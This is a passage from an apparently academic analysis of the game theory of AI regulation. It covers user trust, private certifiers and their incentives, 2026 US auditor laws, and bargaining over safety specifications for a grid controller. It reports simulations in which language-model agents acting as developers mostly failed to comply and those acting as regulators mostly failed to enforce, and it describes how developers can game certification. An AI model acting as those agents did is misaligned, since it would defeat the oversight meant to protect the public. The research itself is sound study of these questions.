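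But if enforcement costs 5, it costs more than the income it protects. Conditional trust then fails unless the government adds a large reward. Trusting conditionally can also leave users worse off, because they give up unsafe systems that were still somewhat useful. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, since regulators must compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff. They recommend that governments invest in their own capacity to assess AI and keep a register of which evaluation applies to which system. A cheap proof check would reduce the cost of enforcement, but only for the work a checker can do.

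In this model, users learn the regulator's record for free and without error. The developers don't compete with each other, so the model leaves out the pressure to race. The regulators may be private auditors, whose pay raises other problems.

### Will users keep checking?

Users who adopt an AI system usually deal with it many times, and they can check it themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. A researcher can therefore observe trust by counting how often a user checks a system's output or looks up its audit.

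In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopt and never check, and some never adopt. Others adopt at first, check every round and leave if the system is unsafe. A fourth group starts the same way but checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds. A fifth group instead checks less often after three unsafe rounds, because it has given up on the developer.

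Safety costs the developer 0.5 a round, and adoption is worth 4. With a fine of 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round from any user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first round. If all users start by adopting, the developer therefore earns more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of them check, so a small share of careful users can protect the rest.

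As long as developers are safe, users who never check do better than those who do. If each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.5, users who never check get 4 a round from a safe developer, those who check every round get 3.5, and those who come to trust the developer get about 3.76. Users who never check therefore spread until so few careful users remain that developers can gain by being unsafe.

Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes:

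- Everyone adopts safe AI without checking. This is stable if the fine is greater than the cost of safety.
- Everyone adopts unsafe AI. This is stable if the fine is less than the cost of safety and unsafe AI is still of some use.
- Nobody adopts, and developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI is harmful, whatever the fine.

A large fine therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. If unsafe AI is harmful, a population that starts without trust can stay that way even when the fine is high enough to sustain safe development.

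They conclude that safe AI needs both serious penalties and affordable checking, but their simulations suggest that cheap checking can sometimes be enough. With a fine of 0.1, only a fifth of the cost of safety, developers became fully safe when checking cost very little. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and when it cost 1, adoption collapsed.

The results were less fragile when users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Safe development then largely persisted at a checking cost of 1 but disappeared at 2. When users and developers tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. The extra experimentation kept some careful users in the population, which helped everyone.

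A proof certificate could make part of this checking almost effortless for a grid operator. The operator's software could recheck the certificate after every update and block any controller that failed the check, so staff would have no reason to become careless about it. Staff would still have to watch for the world model going out of date as people bought electric cars and heat pumps.

### Can journalists do the regulator's work?

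Most users will never read a certificate, so they rely on journalists, academics and other commentators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators to the three-population model as a fourth group with their own interests. A commentator can either spend resources on an investigation that always leads to correct advice, or guess and sometimes be wrong. The commentator's reputation rises or falls with the quality of its advice.

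Investigating pays if it costs less than

(chance that a guess is wrong) × (reputation gained from good advice + reputation lost from bad advice)

A commentator who gains 5 for good advice, loses 1 for bad advice, and whose guesses are wrong half the time will investigate if the cost is no more than 3. Balabanova and colleagues consider costs of 0.5 and 5, so the commentator would investigate at 0.5 but not at 5.

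What else safe development needs depends on whom the commentators investigate.

| Commentators investigate | Safe development is stable if investigating pays and | Do regulators enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Safety costs less than a developer earns from adoption | No |
| Regulators | Safety costs less than the fine, and enforcement costs less than a regulator earns from adoption | Yes |

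When commentators expose unsafe developers directly, users avoid those developers and regulators add nothing. Journalism can then substitute for regulation, which may matter in countries that have no AI regulator. Regulators still have to check developers if commentators can report only on regulators.

The model's weak point is that it fixes the chance that a guess is wrong, which in reality would fall as developers became safer. If only 2% of systems were unsafe, a commentator who recommended everything would be wrong only 2% of the time. With the reputation values above, they would investigate only if the effort took no more than 0.12 from their payoff. Commentators would then investigate less just when investigation was working, as inspectors do in Tsebelis's game. A newspaper also gains more from reporting a scandal than from reporting that a controller passed its checks.

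If the developer publishes the certificate, an independent group could rerun the proof check for much less than a traditional investigation would cost. Like a regulator, the group would still need evidence that the certified controller is the one in use.

### What happens when language models play the roles?

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, also gave these roles to two large language models, Mistral Large and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each game, three copies of the same model acted as user, developer and regulator, without communicating. Their instructions included the payoffs from the three-population model. The researchers varied the cost of regulation, the harm from unsafe AI and the regulator's reward, and ran both one-round and ten-round games. They also compared ordinary trust with trust that depended on the regulator's record.

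In the one-round games, the two models responded to conditional trust in opposite ways.

| Model | Ordinary trust | Conditional trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Users mostly don't adopt, and developers are mixed | Users mostly adopt, and developers mostly comply |
| Mistral Large | Users mostly adopt, and developers mostly comply | Users mostly don't adopt, and developers mostly don't comply |

In ten-round games between GPT-4o agents, developers and regulators cooperated at first and then less, while users trusted little throughout. With Mistral Large agents, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered. The researchers also gave one agent at a time a personality, for example by making the regulator strict or the user risk-averse. In most of those games, with both models, users ended up not adopting the AI, developers not complying with the rules and regulators not enforcing them.

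Balabanova and colleagues ran one-round games with the same two models and added a commentator. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and developers mostly acted safely when commentators investigated them directly. Regulators mostly didn't enforce, even in the version where the mathematical model predicts they would.

These results are weak evidence about people or institutions. If replacing one model with another reverses the effect of conditional trust, the simulations can't show which effect to expect from the public. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data, such as distrust of institutions. They don't report in the main text how many times they ran each setting. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose differently.

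The wording of the instructions may also have affected the choices. Balabanova and colleagues print an example that describes each role's actions and then gives the model a choice between Option A and Option B. The example describes the lenient regulator before the strict one and the fast developer before the careful one, but in the payoffs, Option A is the strict or careful choice. The text doesn't connect the letters to the actions. A model that matched Option A to the first action described would have had its options reversed.

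The experiments are more relevant to AI agents that help run a regulator. They suggest that if an agency used a language model to decide which specifications to review, its choice of model could affect how strictly it enforced the rules.

### When is a weak rule worse than none?

The models above are about who will enforce a given rule. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) assume perfect enforcement and ask where the rule should apply. In their leader-follower model, the regulator first sets a minimum safety standard. A company then builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no standard.

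A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each level of safety costs £1m to whichever firm does the work. Left to itself, the specialist would bring a grid controller only to level 2. The general-purpose developer earns £3m if the final product is at level 2, £8m at level 4, and £10m at level 5 or above. Without a rule, the developer does best by building to level 5 itself, for £5m after costs.

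Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least level 4. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to do it, and keep the full £8m. The rule has reduced the controller's safety from level 5 to level 4.

A standard of level 6 would have avoided this. Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards for both firms can improve safety and leave both better off than without regulation, since each firm can rely on the other to do its share. For verified AI, this is a reason to demand proofs from more than just the firm that installs the grid controller. The company that trained the underlying network may be able to make it much easier to verify, but it has less reason to do so if the law makes another firm responsible for the proof.

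## Can private certifiers be relied on?

If a regulator can't hire enough people who can judge a specification or a world model, it could license private firms to do it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their proposal, the government sets a target outcome, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout, and requires every developer to buy oversight from a licensed certifier. Certifiers compete for customers, and the government checks that they achieve the outcome.

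Competition among certifiers is meant to produce better ways to check AI. A certifier would win customers if it found a cheaper way to show that a grid controller meets the limit, perhaps by using a machine-checked proof instead of months of simulation. Certifiers are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, since the government sets that. The updated version of Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that such markets will work everywhere.

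Private certifiers have a conflict of interest because the developers they inspect choose and pay them. Suppose a certifier earns £200,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for ten years. Refusing a certificate could cost the certifier £2m, while granting one wrongly costs it nothing unless someone later traces a blackout to its mistake. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the financial crisis of 2007–8, when banks paid them to rate securities that the banks had issued.

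### Should certifiers earn more when they find violations?

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds certifiers to the evolutionary race model, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that destroys their winnings. A certifier first decides whether to be high-quality, which means paying for the staff and tools needed to catch unsafe developers. Two competing developers see this decision before choosing how to behave. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only under a high-quality certifier.

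In the main example, an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% risk of a setback. A high-quality certifier catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. A low-quality certifier catches nobody. The table shows what a developer earns per round, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Certifier | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
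|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality | 49 | 60 | −1 | 30 |
| High-quality | 49 | 44 | 39 | 25 |

The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma under the low-quality certifier, but under the high-quality one each does better by being safe whatever the other does. (The figure of 44 is based on an undetected developer keeping its full speed advantage. Without that advantage it would be 36, and the conclusion would be the same.) With these numbers, safety becomes risk-dominant once the certifier catches about 42% of unsafe developers.

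However, being high-quality reduces a certifier's profit by 1, and the government can't see directly which certifiers have made the investment. A flat payment to all of them would therefore change nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two other ways to pay them:

- A **bounty** pays a certifier only when it catches an unsafe developer.
- A **vigilant incentive** pays every certifier, but the government takes the money back if the certifier missed an unsafe developer.

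The next table gives a certifier's payoff when the payment is 1.2.

| Developers are | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality certifier | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a high-quality certifier deters the violations that a bounty would have paid it to find, so it loses its whole investment. In the long run, no certifier invests, and developers behave as though there were no certifiers. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. If the bounty were 2 instead of 1.2, a high-quality certifier would earn 0.2 as long as developers were never safe, but it would lose 1 as soon as they responded to it. The inspection game has the same problem, because successful checking removes the reason to keep checking.

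With a vigilant incentive, a certifier is paid for deterring violations as well as for catching them, and in the simulations many certifiers invest. Others don't, because if developers become safe out of habit, a certifier can earn 1.2 instead of 0.2 by not investing in its tools. Some developers then discover that they can get away with being unsafe.

Governments could in effect create a bounty by accident if they ranked certifiers publicly by the number of violations found and a high ranking brought in business. Bova and colleagues add that bounties tempt certifiers to invent or exaggerate violations. That should be less of a problem for formal verification, because a certifier who claims that a controller breaks its specification can be required to produce a scenario that others can rerun.

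### What does the vigilant scheme need?

The payment has to cover the cost of being high-quality, which is 1 in the example, but it shouldn't be much higher. Above about 2.8, certifiers would stay high-quality even if developers never became safe in response, and would slow down developers in races where the competitors would all be better off taking the risk. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation. They find that a market causes less of it than a government inspector with the same detection rate, because certifiers stop investing where they can't deter anyone, though the government inspector reduces risk more.

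Bova and colleagues define overregulation in a way that is unfavourable to formal proof, which can be very slow. If skipping the proof made a developer four times as fast, requiring one would count as overregulation at any setback risk below 75%. Their illustration for language models, with a fourfold speed advantage and a risk around 50%, mostly falls in that range. But this calculation, like the one in the original race model, leaves out harm to the public. When they add public harm equal to a fifth of the benefit of having the technology early, a regulatory market does much more good. With large enough harms, overregulation stops being an important concern.

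A more serious limitation is that the government in the model discovers every violation that a certifier misses. Suppose a careful review of a grid specification costs a certifier £0.5m more than a superficial one. If the government finds every weak specification that was missed, a vigilant payment of just over £0.5m is enough. If it finds one in ten, the payment has to exceed £5m, because a careless certifier keeps the money nine times out of ten. The government could instead require a £5m deposit that a careless certifier would forfeit if caught. This would cost taxpayers less, but few new firms could afford the deposit. Either way, the government needs its own experts, and the shortage of such experts was the reason for licensing certifiers. It needs fewer of them, though, if they only re-examine a sample.

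Bova and colleagues discuss collusion between certifiers and developers but don't model it. In their model, both developers face the same certifier. If each could pick its own, and some certifiers were stricter than others, the choice of certifier would be a prisoner's dilemma. Using the developers' payoffs above, the two developers earn 49 each if both use strict certifiers and 30 each if both use lenient ones. But a developer that switches to a lenient certifier while its rival keeps a strict one earns 60. Developers could therefore sincerely support strict certification for the whole industry while each looked for a lenient certifier.

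### What happened when auditors stopped working for the firms they audited?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

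Under the old system, many reported readings sat just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught only about one in eight. That rate is far below the 42% a certifier needs in the example above, though the settings are very different.

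In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

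The trial supports two assumptions behind the vigilant scheme. Auditors became more truthful when their income depended on accuracy instead of on pleasing a client, and firms polluted less once their auditors were truthful. But the trial introduced several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the repeated measurements or the pay. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a world model is realistic.

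Random assignment also has a drawback for a regulatory market, because a certifier that can't win customers has less reason to develop cheaper methods. As a compromise, the government could choose several qualified certifiers by competition and then assign developers to them at random.

When certification is voluntary, its reliability also depends on who applies. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied the seal that TRUSTe sold to websites that met its privacy rules. He compared sites with and without the seal, using a security company's tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Among certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. BBBOnLine, a competing scheme with stricter requirements, did better. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, not freedom from spam, so some of the untrustworthy sites may have met its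 rules. Visitors who took the seal as a sign of general honesty were still worse off for relying on it.

A similar thing could happen with proofs. Suppose an easy certificate costs any developer £1m. A well-known developer with a good record gains only £0.5m in sales from it, because buyers already trust that developer, while an unknown, careless one gains £3m, so only the careless developer buys it. A stricter standard that would cost the careless developer £4m to meet keeps that developer out, and the certificate may then become valuable enough for good developers to want.

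### How can a developer cheat with a valid proof?

Anyone with the certificate and a checker can test a proof, so a certifier can't expect a false one to go undetected. Proofs therefore prevent the most common kind of dishonesty in the Gujarat trial, where auditors reported false readings. Developers still have other ways to obtain a certificate they don't deserve.

**Choosing an easy specification.** On the toy grid from the first section, a controller that fails to rescue a strained grid 5% of the time has a blackout risk of nearly 5% over 1,000 hours, so nobody can prove that it meets a 1% limit over that period. But if a certifier accepts a 1% limit over 100 hours, the controller passes, because its risk over that time is about 0.5%. Searching for a certifier who will accept such a specification is called specification shopping. A buyer who compares only the 1% figures will not notice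 the difference.

A developer can obtain a favorable proof by choosing a convenient world model. Suppose a better controller fails to rescue a strained grid only 1% of the time. If the model uses demand from mild years, when the grid is strained in 0.1% of hours, the proven risk over 1,000 hours is 1%. In a hot summer, when the grid is strained in 0.5% of hours, the risk is about 5%. The developer can get the lower figure from an honest certifier by hiring several. If five certifiers build their models independently, and each has a 20% chance of producing one that the controller passes, there is a 67% chance that at least one will certify it. The developer can show buyers that certificate and hide the failed attempts. A rule that developers must register every attempt at certification, including failures, would expose this.

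An operator may run a different system from the one that was certified. For example, a certificate may cover a controller as it was in March, but in June the operator retrains the network on new demand data and connects the new version. The March certificate still passes every check. A gatekeeper can prevent this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the controller before it starts and comparing it with the one in the certificate. But the operator may have a second, unverified program that advises staff during emergencies, and they may follow its advice every time. The main controller's fingerprint would still match, so someone would have to visit the control room to find out who or what was making the decisions.

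Assigning certifiers at random would make the first two kinds of shopping much harder, since the developer couldn't choose whose judgement to rely on. It wouldn't reveal a substituted system, though. Surprise visits could, and they are closer to the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

### What do the new American laws reward?

In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on private AI auditors. The laws mainly cover audits of companies' safety procedures rather than formal proofs, but the same incentives apply to both.

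California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public register. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

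In July, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires developers that train the largest AI models and have revenue above $500m to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

| | Vigilant-incentives model | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use a certifier? | Yes | Not under SB 813 | Yes, the largest ones |
| Who pays the certifier? | The developer, plus a government payment | The developer, at market rates | The developer |
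| Can pay depend on the verdict? | The government takes its payment back after a miss | No | No |
| Who can remove a bad certifier? | The government licenses certifiers | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody, as there is no licence |
| Does an audit protect the developer in court? | Not modelled | It counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case | It gives no relief from other legal duties |

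California licenses auditors, but developers don't have to use them. Illinois requires audits without licensing the auditors, so a developer could hire a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit but isn't required to.

Both states ban payments that depend on the audit's result, so a developer cannot openly buy a favourable verdict. But both let the developer choose its auditor, and neither bans rewarding an auditor by hiring it again the next year. The old Gujarat system also let the audited company choose its auditor, and the trial replaced that arrangement. An early draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The only such ban in the summary of the final version is on seeking or accepting a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

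The California laws come closer to a vigilant incentive, because an auditor that loses its designation or registration also loses future income. Under SB 813, the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, failure to follow standards and lapses in cybersecurity. The list doesn't directly include approving a system that later turns out to be dangerous, although the agency could treat this as a reason to doubt the auditor's competence. Losing a designation also matters less if few developers want a designated auditor. If a superficial audit saves $0.5m and the agency would discover it one time in ten, the designation has to be worth more than $5m in future profits to keep the auditor careful.

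SB 813 could create some demand for audits that a court would respect. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, it makes an audit that followed a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer therefore has some reason to get such an audit, but can't rely on a cheap one to protect it completely.

In Illinois, the financial penalties fall on developers. A developer that fails to get an audit or breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1m for the first violation and up to $3m for each later one. For the smallest company covered, these maximum fines are about 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the framework the developer wrote. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the developer define its own risk thresholds. A developer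 can therefore write itself an easy specification without changing auditors.

Illinois helps outsiders check the auditors. The auditor must describe its methods and conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, and may forbid the auditor to take away copies of sensitive material. For a proof, it would be most useful to publish the certificate with the specification and world model, but a grid operator might reasonably object that the world model would help an attacker.

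### Is a weak certification market better than none?

Supporters of the laws see them as the start of a profession. The philanthropic investor Omidyar Network (2026) backed SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary parts of a durable framework for accountability. SB 813's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, argued that California had to act because the federal government would not or could not (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The sponsor of the Illinois law, quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats, wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurred.

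Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. The comparison is a fair argument that private auditing can support trust on a large scale. But companies usually pay their financial auditors too, so it doesn't show that the conflict of interest is harmless.

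Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed that draft as premature. She argued that AI auditing has no objective standards, and that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality and create distrust. Edelman's results support her concern, since an official-looking seal with low requirements can mislead people more than no seal. But standards may never develop if nobody does the audits. SB 813 partly addresses her objection by requiring working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

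Supervision also costs money. In 2025, the agency estimated that running the AB 1405 scheme as then drafted would cost $5m to $10m a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That draft covered enrolling auditors and receiving complaints about them. Complaints are a poor substitute for repeated measurements, because a developer given a lenient audit won't complain and the people at risk may never know that it was lenient.

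Formal verification would let auditors check proofs against the kind of objective standard Bennett wanted, but it would give them no such standard for deciding whether 100 hours is long enough or whether a grid plan must allow for the hottest summer on record.

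## Who decides what has to be proved?

A developer can get an easy specification for one product by finding a lenient certifier, but getting an easy specification written into the rules affects everyone on the grid. Households that want fewer blackouts or protection for their own district have just as much reason as developers to influence the wording.

### ARIA's sociotechnical strand

In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4m for research on how people should make these choices. It later funded six teams, including one led by Markus Brill, on combining people's safety preferences, and one led by Aviv Ovadya, on writing specifications through public deliberation.

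The call covered ways to help representative groups discuss specifications and acceptable risk, and ways to draw up "societal risk curves", which the nuclear and aviation industries use to show how often accidents of at least a given severity may happen. A curve can set a stricter limit on blackouts across a whole region than on blackouts in one village, whereas a single limit applies equally to both. Here are two made-up curves for a power grid.

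| Homes that lose power | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | At most once a year | At most once a year |
| 10,000 or more | Once in 10 years | Once in 100 years |
| 100,000 or more | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |

Curve A requires an outage ten times as large to be ten times as rare, while curve B requires it to be a hundred times as rare. The operator will probably prefer A, people who fear a regional collapse will prefer B, and a village that loses power every year may object to both.

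The call asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to differences that discussion can't resolve. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes that AI systems follow society's preferences where people clearly agree, but this doesn't settle what a system should do where people disagree, and a specification needs a number even in those cases.

ARIA expected some of the results to become bylaws of the organisation doing the programme's machine-learning work, but later cancelled that work. Ammann kept the sociotechnical strand in her 2026 thesis. She would count it a success if specifications came close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection".

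### Bargaining over a blackout limit

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining solution in 1950. For each party, take its utility from an agreement and subtract its fallback, which is the utility it would get if the talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes the product of these gains as large as possible. With utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ and fallbacks *d*₁ and *d*₂, it maximises

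(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than its fallback. Nash assumed that the parties could also agree on a lottery between agreements. He proved that only this solution meets four conditions:

- No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Measuring a party's utility in different units changes nothing.
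- Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

Suppose a developer and the public negotiate a limit on the chance of a blackout over 1,000 hours. Let *r* represent that limit, with 0 meaning a limit of zero and 1 meaning a limit of 2%. The developer's utility is *r*, because looser limits are easier to meet. The public's utility is 1 − *r*², so the first small increases in risk barely reduce it, but later ones reduce it more. If the talks fail, nobody installs the controller and both sides get 0.

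The solution maximises *r*(1 − *r*²), or *r* − *r*³. Its slope is 1 − 3*r*², which is zero when *r* is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The limit is therefore about 1.15%, the developer gets 0.58 and the public gets 0.67.

The main alternative is to add utilities instead of multiplying them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which is critical of this approach, explains the usual argument for it, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a system's choices satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and respect every unanimous preference, the system must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. With equal weights, the sum here is largest at *r* = 0.5. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a public that multiplied its stated utility by ten would lower *r* to 0.05 under this approach, while Nash's solution would stay the same.

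### Why would either side tell the truth?

Nash's solution is still open to other kinds of exaggeration. Suppose the public claims that its utility is 1 − *r*, as though every increase in risk were equally bad. The solution then maximises *r*(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 0.5 and a limit of 1%. The public's true utility rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

The developer can exaggerate its fallback. Suppose it claims it could sell the controller abroad for a utility of 0.3 if the talks failed, although it has no such buyer. The solution now maximises (*r* − 0.3)(1 − *r*²), which gives *r* ≈ 0.69 and a limit of about 1.4%. The table shows both sides' true utilities, with the developer's first.

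| | Public is honest | Public claims 1 − *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is honest** | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| **Developer claims a fallback of 0.3** | 0.69, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.58 |

Each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, the developer does better than if both were honest, but only because its false claim was more effective. Bigger claims can also prevent an agreement. If the developer insists on an *r* of at least 0.7 and the public refuses anything above 0.6, both get 0, although any limit between zero and 2% would have been better for both.

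Nobody can directly observe how much the public minds a blackout, and a side that is honest out of principle loses to one that isn't. The process therefore needs rules that make honesty each party's best choice, which economists call incentive-compatible rules. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two greedy agents sharing a cake. The agent that cuts the cake will cut equal pieces if it has to choose second.

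They also cite the revelation principle, a theorem about what such rules can achieve. If a process produces some result in equilibrium when people misreport strategically, an incentive-compatible process can produce the same result. Designers therefore need to consider only processes that reward honesty. If none of those gives the limit they want, a more complicated negotiation won't either.

In the blackout example, the public always prefers a stricter limit, so it will send whatever report produces one, regardless of what it really thinks. If a rule sets one definite limit, involves no payments, and makes honesty each side's best choice whatever the other side says, the limit cannot depend on how much the public minds the risk or how much the developer would gain from it.

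### What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rule out?

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a more general result in the 1970s. Suppose people can rank three or more options in any order, and a rule picks one winner from their rankings. If every option can win under some set of rankings, then either the rule always picks the same person's favourite, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

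Misreporting a preference doesn't always make the outcome worse. For example, nine councils vote for a strict, medium or loose limit, and the limit with the most votes wins. Four prefer loose, then medium. Three prefer strict, then medium. Two prefer medium, then strict. If they vote honestly, loose wins with four votes. If the three that prefer strict vote for medium instead, medium wins with five votes, and five of the nine councils prefer medium to loose.

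The theorem assumes that the rule doesn't use chance or payments. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where no one can gain by misreporting under majority voting. It also doesn't show how often people could gain by misreporting, or whether they would notice the opportunity. Designers can avoid the theorem's result in several ways, but each has a drawback.

Suppose preferences are restricted so that each council has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. The rule can then be to pick the median of the favourites the councils name. If five councils name 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the median is 1%. The council that wants 0.5% can't lower the median by naming zero, although doing so would lower the average from 1.04% to 0.94%. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so a district with many people on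 home dialysis counts for no more than any other. It is also harder to apply to a whole risk curve or a specification with many clauses, and with only two parties there is no middle one.

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Zhang and colleagues describe, each party pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Suppose the choice is between limits of 1% and 2%. The looser limit is worth £3m to the developer and costs each of two towns £2m. Together the towns would lose more than the developer would gain, so the mechanism picks 1%. If either town were absent, the mechanism would pick 2% and the other two parties would be £1m better off overall, so each town pays £1m. As long as the limit stays at 1%, a town can't reduce this payment by misreporting its loss.

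But the towns are paying to be protected from someone else's risk, and a poor town may be unable to pay. The towns can also cheat together. If both claim they would lose £5m, neither claim changes the result on its own, so neither town pays anything.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how stakeholders could govern AI agents, instead uses payments to reward honest judgements, through a score calculated from other stakeholders' reports. Such a reward would have to be large to influence a developer with millions of pounds at stake.

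An auditor could ask the developer to name its foreign buyer. If the public is honest, lying about this fallback raises the developer's utility from 0.58 to 0.69. If a developer caught lying loses the deal, catching 16% of false claims is enough to remove the incentive to lie. But audits cost money, and they work only for claims that leave evidence, such as those about costs and contracts, and not for claims about how much people dread a blackout.

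### Who gets a seat?

Even if everyone is honest, the result depends on who takes part. Suppose the public negotiates as two towns, each with a utility of 1 − *r*². Nash's solution then multiplies three utilities instead of two, and *r* falls from 0.58 to 0.45. Instead, *r* rises to 0.71 if the developer brings in its main supplier as a separate party with a utility of *r*. Adding a party changes the result even though nobody's preferences have changed, so both sides have a reason to argue for more seats of their own.

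*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) concludes that methods for combining preferences seem unable to settle whose preferences should count, how to measure them or which method to use. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the weight each group gets should also be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder, and the first decision they would open to them is whether to use AI for a task at all.

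Some of those people can't take part. If the grid crosses a border, a blackout may spread to people who have no vote in the country that sets the limit. Others haven't yet moved to the area or been born. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent a public that lacks the technical knowledge to take part directly. This helps, but an advocacy group may have its own reasons to exaggerate, such as impressing its donors. Bachmann and colleagues also accept that identifying marginalised groups and giving them power takes institutional work, which a formula can help evaluate but can't replace.

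Frontier AI developers still partly decide whether the public has any say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore scores companies on whether they have a structured process for seeking public input on how much risk they will tolerate.

### Does bargaining reproduce existing power?

A seat in the negotiation is worth less to a party with a weak fallback. Suppose a region's old grid fails so often that going without the new controller is worth −1 to the public instead of 0. Nash's solution now maximises *r*(2 − *r*²), which gives *r* ≈ 0.82 and a limit of about 1.6%. The public's utility is 0.33 instead of 0.67, so people with a worse electricity supply get less protection from the new system.

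A critic can therefore say that the formula turns existing inequality into a specification, and that mathematical proof then makes it look neutral. Under the formula, an operator that expected to negotiate next year could even gain by neglecting the old equipment this year. A defender would point out that the region still gains a lot from the deal, since 0.33 is much better than −1, and that a solution that ignored fallbacks might propose terms the stronger side would refuse.

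One reply is to fix a minimum for everyone before the bargaining starts. If the law caps the limit at 1%, *r* can't exceed 0.5, and the public gets at least 0.75 from any deal. The parties would settle at exactly 0.5, and the developer would gain nothing by inventing a fallback of 0.3. But a minimum protects people only if the stronger side still wants the deal. If the developer really could get 0.6 elsewhere, it would leave, and the region would keep its old grid.

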